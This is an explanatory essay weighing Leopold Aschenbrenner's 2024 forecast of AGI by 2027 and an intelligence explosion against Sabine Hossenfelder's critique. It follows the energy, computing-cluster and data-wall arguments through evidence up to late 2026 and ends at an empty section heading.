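# Sabine Hossenfelder's Critique of Leopold Aschenbrenner's Intelligence-Explosion Forecast

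## What Aschenbrenner forecast and how Hossenfelder answered

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay on the future of artificial intelligence. He had done economics research at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and had worked at OpenAI until it fired him. He forecast that AI would match human researchers by about 2027 and far surpass them by the end of the decade. Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theoretical physicist with a large YouTube following, answered him the same month. She agreed with much of the essay but rejected its central prediction of an "intelligence explosion", in which progress becomes very rapid once AI systems do the research that improves AI.

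### The forecast

Aschenbrenner forecasts that developers will train models with more and more effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. By about 2027, this growth would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AGI would then take over AI research, and by the end of the decade millions of automated researchers would bring about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks.

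Aschenbrenner's working test for AGI is whether a system could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Such a system could set off an intelligence explosion without being able to drive a truck. In his first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), he allows that robotics may take longer and that regulation may slow the spread of AI through medicine and law.

Aschenbrenner counts progress in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two are a factor of one hundred, and half an OOM is a factor of a little over three. He estimates that the computing power behind leading models has grown by about 0.5 OOM a year, and that better algorithms have added about another 0.5. Because the two gains multiply, their OOMs add, so effective compute grows by about one OOM, or tenfold, each year. At that rate, the four years from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 to 2027 add up to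 4 OOMs, a factor of ten thousand.

Aschenbrenner's best guess is higher, about 5 OOMs, or a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months to train, he writes, a leading company in 2027 could train an equivalent model in a minute. He reaches this total by comparing the four years from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to GPT-4 with the next four years.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 (forecast) |
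|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |

The fifth OOM does not come from the trend. Aschenbrenner calls 2 OOMs of extra computing power very likely and 3 only plausible, since 3 would require a training cluster (a set of connected AI chips that train one model together) costing over $100 billion. Two OOMs from computing power and two from algorithms make 4. To reach 5, developers must build something close to the bigger cluster or find better algorithms than he expects. The fifth OOM matters because he predicts another leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and a gain of 4 falls just short of the range of that earlier leap, while 5 falls within it.

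The figure for computing power is the best supported. It comes from estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, and covers about fifteen years. The best data on algorithms come from image recognition, where the computing power needed for a given score on ImageNet, a standard test, fell by about 0.5 OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, but with wider margins of error, and the leading companies no longer publish the data that would narrow them. Aschenbrenner partly makes up for the missing data by comparing prices. In 2024 Google was selling a model that came close to the original GPT-4, which had cost 57 to 85 times as much. He concedes that such prices reflect the cost of running a model, which may not track the cost of training one.

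Everything after early 2024 is extrapolation. Aschenbrenner defends it by arguing that, after more than a decade of steady gains in algorithms, the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects a sudden halt.

Besides growth in effective compute, he expects gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it has. Examples include letting a model work through a problem step by step and giving it tools or memory. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it according to how well it did, can serve the same purpose. Aschenbrenner calls these gains the hardest to quantify and leaves them out of the total. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured some past gains by testing versions of GPT-4 on tasks that require a model to act on its own over many steps. The base model succeeded on 5% of them,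 the version that OpenAI released on 20%, and the same model with better later training and tools on nearly 40%. The forecast needs further gains, large enough to turn a chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker" that can work independently on a project for weeks. In 2024 nobody had yet done the engineering this would require, so this part of the forecast was a judgement.

The link between OOMs and intelligence is even less precise. Aschenbrenner likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and reasons that another jump of the same size would reach expert level. He admits that the analogy is "highly imperfect", and no measurement ties an OOM to a school year. For the step from AGI to superintelligence, he estimates that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At 0.5 OOM a year, a decade of progress is 5 OOMs. That is as much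 progress in one year from algorithms alone as he expects from algorithms and computing power combined in the four years to 2027.

Aschenbrenner hedges more than his dates alone suggest. He opens the chapter by calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and later writes that the world is on course for it but immediately adds that the error bars are large. He thinks progress could stall at the "data wall", the point at which developers have used most of the useful text available for training. He also thinks the fast gains are temporary, because spending cannot keep multiplying and chips can become specialised for AI only once. He writes that if AGI does not arrive within five to ten years, it may be a long way off.

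### The video and the article

Hossenfelder first replied in a ten-minute YouTube video, "Is the Intelligence-Explosion Near? A Reality Check", which was circulating by 14 June 2024. On 20 June the science magazine Nautilus published her article *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024). She appears to have released no transcript of the video, so the article is the written source for her argument.

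Hossenfelder agrees with much of Aschenbrenner's forecast. She expects AI to outsmart humans before long because the human brain is slow and "makes constant mistakes", so a machine that merely thought faster and avoided faulty conclusions would have a dramatic effect on the world. She accepts that developers will soon unhobble their models, and herself predicts that symbolic reasoning (working with explicit rules of logic) will be a "big game changer". She writes that soon after AI outsmarts people, it will be able to research itself and improve its own algorithms.

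She also largely agrees with the second half of the essay, which is about security. She thinks governments dramatically underestimate how much power a superintelligence would give to whoever holds it. She predicts that once they understand this, they will try to take control of AGI and severely limit its use, though she stresses that she does not want this to happen. She takes seriously the problem of aligning a superintelligence with human values, but worries first about people abusing one to rule the world.

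These concessions narrow the dispute a good deal. By AGI, Aschenbrenner means AI that can do AI research, and everything later in his forecast follows from it. Hossenfelder gives no date for it beyond "soon", but she comes close to accepting the first half of his forecast.

Hossenfelder writes in Nautilus that she gets "off the bus" at the claim that self-improving AI will bring extremely rapid progress in science, technology and society. She argues that Aschenbrenner underestimates two limiting factors, energy and data. On energy, she points to his projection of a cluster drawing 100 gigawatts by 2030, roughly the output of 100 large power plants. On data, she argues that AI companies have already used the data that was easy to get and that their models lack, among other things, tacit knowledge, the know-how people haven't written down.

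Hossenfelder does not list computing power as a limit, but she does discuss the difficulty of building the clusters, which need components, permits and people, and "everything that needs to be done by people is very slow". She says the same of Aschenbrenner's "industrial explosion", in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, and physical production grows very rapidly. The slowness of physical construction arguably matters more to her argument than either of the limits she lists. She returns to it at the end, concluding that people in frontier research "vastly overestimate the pace at which the world can be changed".

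Early on, Hossenfelder writes that she does not believe the intelligence explosion is going to happen, but her closing line says only that it "isn't as near as he thinks". The closing line fits the video's title and her expectation that the robot revolution will take decades. It is also more consistent with her view that AGI will almost certainly unlock huge progress in science, because it can read more of the literature than any human can. AGI might find, for instance, that a compound that failed against one illness could work against another. She seems to expect large changes from AGI but to disagree with Aschenbrenner about how fast they will come.

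### The remark about money

Hossenfelder also quotes Aschenbrenner's website, where he describes himself as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI. She finds it "maybe not so surprising" that someone who makes money from AGI coming soon argues that it will. She adds that his argument is still worth considering, and she spends the rest of the article on it.

That gives the point about the right weight. A financial stake is a good reason to be wary of the claims in Aschenbrenner's essay that readers must take on trust. He relies on San Francisco rumours about enormous chip orders and, on the data wall, on the confidence of insiders such as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who has a stake of his own. But Aschenbrenner's firm has no bearing on whether computing power grew by 0.5 OOM a year, since that estimate is Epoch AI's and others can check it. The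 stake also doesn't show whether the belief or the business came first, because someone who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 would have every reason to start such a firm.

### Replies and reactions

Neither Aschenbrenner nor any prominent supporter appears to have answered Hossenfelder in public. The only substantive direct reply came from John K. Clark, a commenter on the blog of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Clark, who thought the essay was the most brilliant analysis of AI he had seen, posted his reply under the video and copied it into the comments on Aaronson's own post, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that AI can learn from synthetic data, which AI systems produce themselves, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo had done by playing against itself. On energy, he wrote that China had built new power stations equal to the entire American supply in a decade, and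 that the United States lacked only the will to do the same.

Another commenter, "fred", objected that a game of Go has a clear winner, whereas a machine has no such clear test of whether it has written a good essay about happiness. Clark also did not address most of Hossenfelder's point about construction. Even if he is right about the power stations, someone must still build the chips, factories and robots.

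The defence of the forecast therefore has to come from the essay, in which Aschenbrenner anticipates several of her objections, and from people who defended it in general terms. Some of that general support is weak. *Artificial Intelligence*, an undated page of teaching videos from the Australian National University, recommends the essay and adds that it "has held up well", but this does not answer her objection about power plants.

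Aaronson had known Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, where both worked with the team studying how to control superintelligence, and he wrote as a friend. He called the essay "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read" and praised its clarity and concreteness. He did not endorse its dates, and wrote that he did not know how the predictions would look from 2030. When a reader asked how anyone could be sure that each gain in intelligence would not require exponentially more computing power, Aaronson replied that "we genuinely don't know", and that Aschenbrenner acknowledged as much. He thought the essay's rebuttals on alignment "pretty weak". Still, after the surprise of conversational chatbots, he put the burden of proof on those who saw no appreciable chance of danger in the near future. Another reader had given up at the promise of superintelligence by the end of the decade and doubted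 that Aschenbrenner had the background to judge when AGI would come, and Aaronson asked in reply whether anyone did.

The most detailed response came from Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and who had Aschenbrenner review a draft. Mowshowitz, in *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions* (2024), broke the essay into numbered claims and gave most of them a probability. His gravest reservation concerned safety: he thought Aschenbrenner treated alignment as ordinary engineering when it was a problem of "impossible-level" difficulty that people must solve on the first try. (Hossenfelder, oddly, describes the same part of the essay as a discussion of why alignment will be "basically impossible".)

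He gave an 85% chance that the trend lines would hold until computing power ran into physical constraints, and about a 50% chance that they would turn into the abilities Aschenbrenner expected. If AI workers capable of AI research arrived, he gave a 90% chance that the world would be transformed within a few years. Multiplying these figures gives a little under 40% for the whole chain, with no fixed deadline. For timing, he cited a prediction market's 33% chance of a drop-in remote worker by the end of 2027. He warned that all his numbers were tentative and might not be consistent.

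Hossenfelder accepts that AI will soon reach the level of a researcher but rejects the rapid progress afterwards. Mowshowitz thought reaching that level soon was about as likely as not, and rapid progress afterwards very likely. He gave 90% to the claim that bottlenecks other than power would not hold progress back for long. He thought power was about 80% likely to become a limiting factor, but was 90% confident that the United States could meet the need with natural gas if it wanted to.

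## Whether the power and the computing clusters can be built in time

Like Mowshowitz, Aschenbrenner thinks natural gas could power the clusters. He argues this in the essay's chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, where he also projects the 100-gigawatt cluster that Hossenfelder finds hard to believe. He estimates the size of the largest training cluster in 2030 by assuming that computing power keeps growing by about 0.5 OOM a year.

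### The table and the arithmetic

Aschenbrenner measures clusters in H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip when he wrote. At half an order of magnitude (0.5 OOM) a year, the largest cluster grows tenfold every two years.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
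| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity |

The power column is based on 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so 100 million of them need 100 GW. Over a year, that comes to 876 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of the 4,250 that the United States generates. The 1-kilowatt figure is rough. An H100 draws 700 watts, but SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, put the total at about 1,400 watts with cooling, networking and storage included. At that rate, the 2030 cluster would need 140 GW. Aschenbrenner uses 1 kilowatt because he expects modest efficiency gains.

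Aschenbrenner proposes using natural gas from the Marcellus and Utica shale, the gas fields around Pennsylvania. They were producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day, which he estimates could generate just under 150 GW with simple generators, or 250 GW with combined-cycle plants, which use their own waste heat to generate more electricity. Powering a 100 GW cluster would take about 1,200 new wells. One rig drills roughly three wells a month, so 40 rigs would finish in ten months. The Marcellus had about 40 rigs at the time and 80 as recently as 2019. Gas plants cost a little under $1,000 per kilowatt, or about $100 billion for 100 GW. A combined-cycle plant takes about two years to build.

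Aschenbrenner's drilling figures are somewhat optimistic even on his own assumptions. He assumes each new well produces 0.01 billion cubic feet a day, so 1,200 wells would supply about 83 GW through combined-cycle plants and under 50 GW through simple generators. Reaching 100 GW would take between about 1,440 and 2,400 wells. He also says that a single rig could replace the wells as they ran dry, but the lifetime output he gives for a well implies more than 20 replacements a month, which would take at least seven rigs. Even so, forty rigs could drill 2,400 wells in 20 months, so gas would still not be the limiting factor.

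Aschenbrenner agrees with Hossenfelder that power is the problem, but they disagree about how fast it can be solved. He calls power probably the biggest constraint on supply and notes that US electricity generation had grown barely 5% in a decade. The harder part, he writes, would be building enough generators and turbines, which "wouldn't be trivial". But he describes the barriers as "entirely self-made", meaning climate pledges, permits, utility regulation and environmental reviews that make a few years' work take ten.

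Aschenbrenner worries less about chips. In 2024, AI chips took up less than 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, and a year of TSMC's entire advanced output would have been enough for the 2030 cluster. Memory and the advanced packaging that connects it to the chips were already scarcer. Other clusters and the computers that run AI products would also need chips, so he thinks TSMC would have to build dozens of new factories at about $20 billion each.

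### What Hossenfelder disputes

Hossenfelder counts a typical power plant as 1 GW, so building the 2028 cluster would also mean building ten plants. She then asks what they would run on, quotes the figure of 1,200 wells, and suggests that if gas fails "they can just go the Sam Altman-way" and use nuclear fusion. The fusion remark, which refers to OpenAI's chief executive, is a joke, and she offers no evidence against the number of wells, the cost of the plants or the two years.

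Her better argument, in Nautilus, is that a manufacturer can't greatly increase output of one advanced product unless the suppliers of all its components expand too. As evidence that such work is slow, she cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, which spent $20 million and several years just planning its next collider. The comparison is weak because a collider is a unique machine, while AI companies put up similar buildings repeatedly.

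Hossenfelder offers only incredulity against the prediction of a 100 GW cluster within six years. She attributes belief in it to "group-thinking" among people who have lost touch with the real world. Her objection would have been much stronger with an estimate of how long turbines or permits would take. Aschenbrenner's argument has a similar gap, because he says how long a plant takes to build but not how many turbines the world's factories can deliver in a year.

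### What developers have built

Aschenbrenner's trend implies a cluster of about 300,000 H100-equivalents and 300 MW in mid-2025, a year after the essay. Epoch AI, which tracks data centres through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, put the largest site at about 300,000 H100-equivalents that June. This site, New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had 398 MW of power for computing hardware, excluding cooling.

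By the end of November 2026, the largest operating site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.475 million H100-equivalents and its IT power at 1,246 MW. Cooling and other overheads usually add 20 to 50%, which would bring the total to 1.5 to 1.9 GW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $55 billion for a site of this size. Aschenbrenner had forecast 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 GW and tens of billions of dollars for 2026. He was right on all three, though slightly low on chips and power.

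A data centre's size is only a rough measure of a training cluster's size, though. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. SpaceXAI also shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. A company's total number of chips is an even rougher measure. Aschenbrenner notes that Meta had bought 350,000 H100s but had only about 45,000 in its largest training clusters.

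The forecast looks much worse for 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as the largest under construction, with 2,263 MW of IT power by the second quarter of 2028. Including cooling, that is about 2.7 GW, roughly a quarter of the 10 GW in Aschenbrenner's table. Epoch AI expects about 80% of such estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and an error of that size would still leave the site far below 10 GW.

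The shortfall in computing capacity is smaller than the shortfall in power. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Meta's Hyperion site would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, while Aschenbrenner forecast 10 million. Hyperion would need less than half a kilowatt of IT power per H100-equivalent, so chips are becoming more efficient faster than he assumed. He did write that he would expect an efficiency breakthrough to lead to more computing rather than less power use.

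Epoch AI researchers had already published a much lower forecast for power demand. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened, between 2019 and early 2025. Computing performance had grown 2.5-fold a year, half of it from more chips and half from better ones. Power demand had doubled each year, and hardware cost had grown almost as fast. They extended these trends to June 2030 and projected a system with 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a power demand of 9 GW.

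| | Aschenbrenner | Pilz and colleagues | Largest site operating or under construction (IT power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.2 GW, operating |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 2 GW | 2.3 GW, under construction |
| 2030 | 100 GW | 9 GW | – |

Most of the difference comes from compounding, since doubling every year for six years multiplies power by 64, while growth of 0.5 OOM a year multiplies it by 1,000. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the extrapolation for 2026 proved too low. Epoch AI has since found that the record for a single site doubled every ten months from mid-2024. But even if that pace held until the end of 2030, the largest site would have about 37 GW of IT power, or a little under 50 GW with cooling.

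The projects now under construction suggest that the trend won't hold. Going from Colossus 2 in November 2026 to Fairwater Wisconsin in the spring of 2028 implies a doubling time of about 21 months. Sites not yet counted could still change this, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has begun, and its *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. A campus begun early in 2027 could therefore open before the end of 2028, but to reach 10 GW it would have to be almost four times the size of Fairwater Wisconsin.

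Companies have announced campuses on that scale. In August, Deutscher (2026) reported one such deal in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. Musk has named a proposed 6 GW campus in Arizona Colossus 3, but according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center in Arizona* (2026), the county had not yet approved it in late November, and the state's attorney general had asked for a delay. Construction can also lag far behind plans. Meta plans 7.5 GW at Hyperion, while Epoch AI projects about 1.6 GW of IT power there in 2028.

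Aschenbrenner's forecasts look better when the sites are added up. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling, and most opened in 2024 or later. In under three years, developers built data centres that can use the output of about twenty of Hossenfelder's typical power plants, although much of that electricity may come from plants that already existed. Aschenbrenner forecast that AI worldwide would use the equivalent of 5% of US electricity in 2026, or about 24 GW on average. If the tracked sites hold about half of the world's AI capacity and run at 60 to 80% of their limit, AI worldwide uses between 24 and 33 GW, so he was about right. But the 99 sites' combined capacity is only a fifth of what he projected for one cluster in 2030.

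That cluster might not have to be in one place. Hossenfelder assumes that it should be compact, because data has to travel further in a larger one. Aschenbrenner says in a footnote that power would be much easier to find for 100 sites, but he calls the feasibility of spreading training over many locations a key uncertainty. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google DeepMind had already trained Gemini 1.0 across several supercomputers, as OpenAI had GPT-4.5, and they expect power shortages to push companies to spread training out further. Linking sites could make 10 GW feasible in 2028, but it would help less with the 2030 target, because someone would still have to generate 100 GW.

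### Turbines, transformers and electricians

Aschenbrenner's gas plan has run into trouble at the step he thought would be hardest. Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of the essay's predictions against evidence up to May 2026, reports that waiting times for the largest gas turbines had reached six years and that manufacturers had sold their output through 2027. Dubach is a commentator, not a turbine maker, and six years is presumably the long end of the range. McBeth, in *AI’s Biggest Problem Isn’t Chips—It’s Electricity*, cites a Wall Street Journal report of a "yearslong" wait, which supports the claim of long delays but doesn't confirm the six-year figure.

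Even a four-year wait for turbines would be too long to meet the schedule. A company that already has its turbines can reasonably expect to build a combined-cycle plant in two years, but one that orders them at the end of 2026 would not receive them until the end of 2030. Only turbines already on order, or smaller machines with shorter queues, could help a cluster due that year. Dubach counts over 250 GW of gas capacity in the US development pipeline. That is nominally more than enough, but it also has to serve every other customer, and none of it generates power yet.

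Dubach nevertheless scores power as one of Aschenbrenner's successes. He concludes that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts he examined had come true, gained support or were on track by May 2026. Aschenbrenner said early that power would be scarcer than chips, and he was right that companies would turn to gas despite their climate pledges. Meta, for instance, ordered ten gas plants for Hyperion. But these successes do not show that his dates for 10 GW and 100 GW are right, and the turbine shortage that confirms his view of power as the obstacle makes those dates harder to meet.

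It also supports Hossenfelder's point about components, and labour shortages support her remark that human work is slow. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can’t be vibe-coded away*, describes a shortage of electricians, line workers and other tradespeople for the data-centre boom. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) finds growing trouble with power, supply chains, local opposition and new legislation. Uptime Institute still counted 84 new proposals for sites of more than 100 MW each in the first half of 2026.

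Money could become a limit too. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar, 100 GW cluster implies a cost of about $10 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI (2025) gives a typical cost of $29 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which would bring the total to nearly $3 trillion. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the capital spending of five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. But in a later study of Anthropic, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

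Hossenfelder returned to the subject in a video titled "AI Will Hit a Wall in 2026, if nothing changes", which was online by May 2026. According to ChatYT's automated summary, she said that data centres' demand for electricity would rise sharply by 2027, that the United States had invested too little in its grid, and that a shortage of transformers was already stalling projects. She also cited Musk's observation that chip production was growing faster than the electricity supply.

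The shortages were real, but the wall did not appear in 2026. The largest site's IT power roughly doubled, from 626 MW in December 2025 to 1,246 MW in November 2026. The nearest thing to a wall is a lull in growth. In June, Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* predicted that no site would have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI did not attribute the lull to a lack of electricity, and expected growth to return to trend soon afterwards. Hossenfelder can still defend her prediction, because she qualified it with "if nothing changes" and companies have been changing things. Some now install their own gas turbines on site, and suppliers are converting old jet engines into generators.

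### Whether AGI needs the largest cluster

In a parenthesis that Hossenfelder doesn't mention, Aschenbrenner writes that it is "pretty likely we'll only need a ~$100B cluster, or less, for AGI". The trillion-dollar cluster might be used to train and run superintelligence, or to reach AGI if that is harder than he expects. Missing the 100 GW target would therefore not refute his date for AGI.

At Epoch AI's typical cost, $100 billion buys about 2.3 GW of server power, almost exactly what Microsoft is building in Wisconsin. Colossus 2 already has about 150 times the capacity that Aschenbrenner attributes to the GPT-4 cluster, or 2.2 OOMs more. That is enough for the 2 OOMs of extra computing power he considered very likely by the end of 2027, provided one developer could use the whole site for a training run as long as GPT-4's. The third OOM, which he called only plausible, would take 10 million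 H100-equivalents, and no single site is on course to have that many by then. Dubach misses this distinction between what Aschenbrenner considered very likely and what he considered only plausible when he writes that Aschenbrenner's argument requires AGI to arrive on a 10 GW cluster.

However, Aschenbrenner doesn't derive the $100 billion figure, which is only as reliable as his judgement that another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 will produce an AI researcher. If a cluster of that size falls short, the backlog of turbine orders will delay the next tenfold increase.

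Hossenfelder also never contested the date defended in the parenthesis. She disputes what Aschenbrenner expects to happen afterwards. The power shortage could matter more then, because automated researchers would need computing power for their experiments. But Aschenbrenner expects their early gains to come mainly from improving algorithms on existing clusters. A delay in building the 100 GW cluster would slow an intelligence explosion only if the existing ones weren't enough.

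## Whether AI runs out of things to learn from

Hossenfelder names data as the other limit besides energy. She argues in Nautilus that language models have already absorbed much of what is online. People post new text every day, but it adds little to what is already there, and most of it merely keeps a model up to date. To improve, models need tacit knowledge and facts about physical objects that video doesn't show. Better algorithms won't supply either, because "a computer can't learn from what isn't there".

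Hossenfelder makes one claim about text and another about the physical world, and evidence against the first may not refute the second. Developers could overcome a shortage of text and still lack the data to teach a model how hard to grip an egg. Tacit knowledge falls partly under each claim, since a plumber's is largely physical and an accountant's is not.

### The data wall

Aschenbrenner concedes much of the claim about text. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* he notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on over 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, holds over 100 trillion tokens, but removing duplicates leaves about 30 trillion, and a lot of the web is junk. Public code comes to only a few trillion. He writes that without a new approach, progress would plateau despite the investment. He sees "a very real chance" of such a plateau, in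 which case AI might matter about as much as the internet has.

Developers can train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites earlier work which found that about four passes do almost no harm, that useful gains continue to about 16 passes, and that gains end at 40. Four passes over Llama 3's text would be equivalent to 60 trillion tokens. Under the usual rule, model size and data should grow together, so four times the data supports about 16 times the computing power, or 1.2 OOMs. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 0.5 OOMs a year, computing power would grow that much in less than two and a half years.

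He is also betting that models can learn more from each page. He writes that a model in training skims a mathematics textbook once, while a student reads a few pages, talks them over and tries the problems until they make sense. Synthetic data, self-play and reinforcement learning are attempts to give models something similar. Like Clark, he cites AlphaGo, which imitated human experts before it began playing against itself. In 2024 he could offer little direct evidence that these methods would work for language models, because companies kept their results secret.

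### Learning from checked attempts

A model can gain skill without new human text. Suppose it must find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. It makes 100 attempts, and a short program checks each one by multiplying the two numbers. Most attempts fail. One rewrites 8,051 as 8,100 − 49, which is 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), and gives the answer 83 and 97. The program confirms the product, and training makes the steps of that attempt more likely in future. After many such problems, the model tries this method readily, though nobody wrote out a solution for it.

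So Hossenfelder's maxim is too strong. Rules have consequences that no text states, and a model can learn them by trial and error. But this method works only if the model sometimes succeeds and its attempts can be checked automatically. Code and mathematics can be checked this way, unlike an essay about happiness. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists both among the fields where good text is scarcest, so the method can help where it is badly needed. The paper also lists medical data, but checking a medical answer may take a clinical trial.

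The gains may not spread far beyond the tasks developers choose. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on several measures when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived. Developers were using more reinforcement learning by then, but also more computing power per answer, so the cause is uncertain. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

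### Whether text is running out

Fresh text is getting scarcer relative to computing power because the web grows roughly linearly, while the computing power used for training grows exponentially. In *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, 姚 (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that developers will nearly exhaust good public text between 2026 and 2032. The shortage is worse in some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan (2026) in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*.

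Synthetic text can add to the supply of training data, but errors may build up if developers repeatedly train models on other models' output. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tries to prevent this by basing synthetic text on human documents. The system is rewarded for producing text that is coherent, faithful to its source and useful for teaching the model what it hasn't yet learned.

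Better data selection also helps. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. This supports Hossenfelder's view that data matters a lot, but it also shows how much developers gained by collecting and filtering web text better. The tests used roughly a million times less computing power than GPT-4, however, and the benefit may shrink in larger models. Patel and Han warn that progress could stall if synthetic data doesn't work well, because filtering a fixed stock of text can bring only limited gains.

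### Pretraining loss since 2022

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The best public evidence on whether it has stalled is OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which its chief scientist published in November 2026 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

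*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. In terms of probability, the typical chance given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A developer that had run out of useful training material would be unlikely to produce such a curve. Anthropic's loss has also been falling, according to the curve its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

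OpenAI tested its models on its own code, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample was small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though he doubts this himself.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation of the bend in METR's graph: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep decline is partly catching up and may not last. But the slow years would then also be due to trouble at OpenAI, not a shortage of text. The falling loss could mean either that synthetic data got OpenAI past the data wall or that the wall was further away than Aschenbrenner feared. Either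 way, the shortage Hossenfelder described had not stopped pretraining from improving by late 2026.

### Base models or unhobbling

A year earlier, pretraining had looked much less healthy. *Retrospective Book Review*, published in the newsletter AGI Friday in about October 2025, called GPT-4.5 underwhelming as a base model, meaning a model that has only been pretrained. But the reviewer thought that Aschenbrenner's forecast was holding up well on unhobbling, and that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was at least as big a leap as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The reviewer asked whether getting all the gains from unhobbling would vindicate Aschenbrenner or mean that language models were close to a plateau.

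OpenAI's record supports the reviewer's impression. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that o3 had about the same pretraining loss as the earlier GPT-4o but scored 149 on capability, compared with GPT-4o's 127. He attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. From GPT-5.3 on, the base models also improved quickly, so the plateau didn't happen.

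Which kind of gain came first hardly matters for the data wall, because Aschenbrenner had proposed reinforcement learning as one way past it. The order matters more for his count of OOMs, which left out unhobbling. He expected base models to improve steadily, but OpenAI's barely improved for most of three years.

### New proofs and old papers

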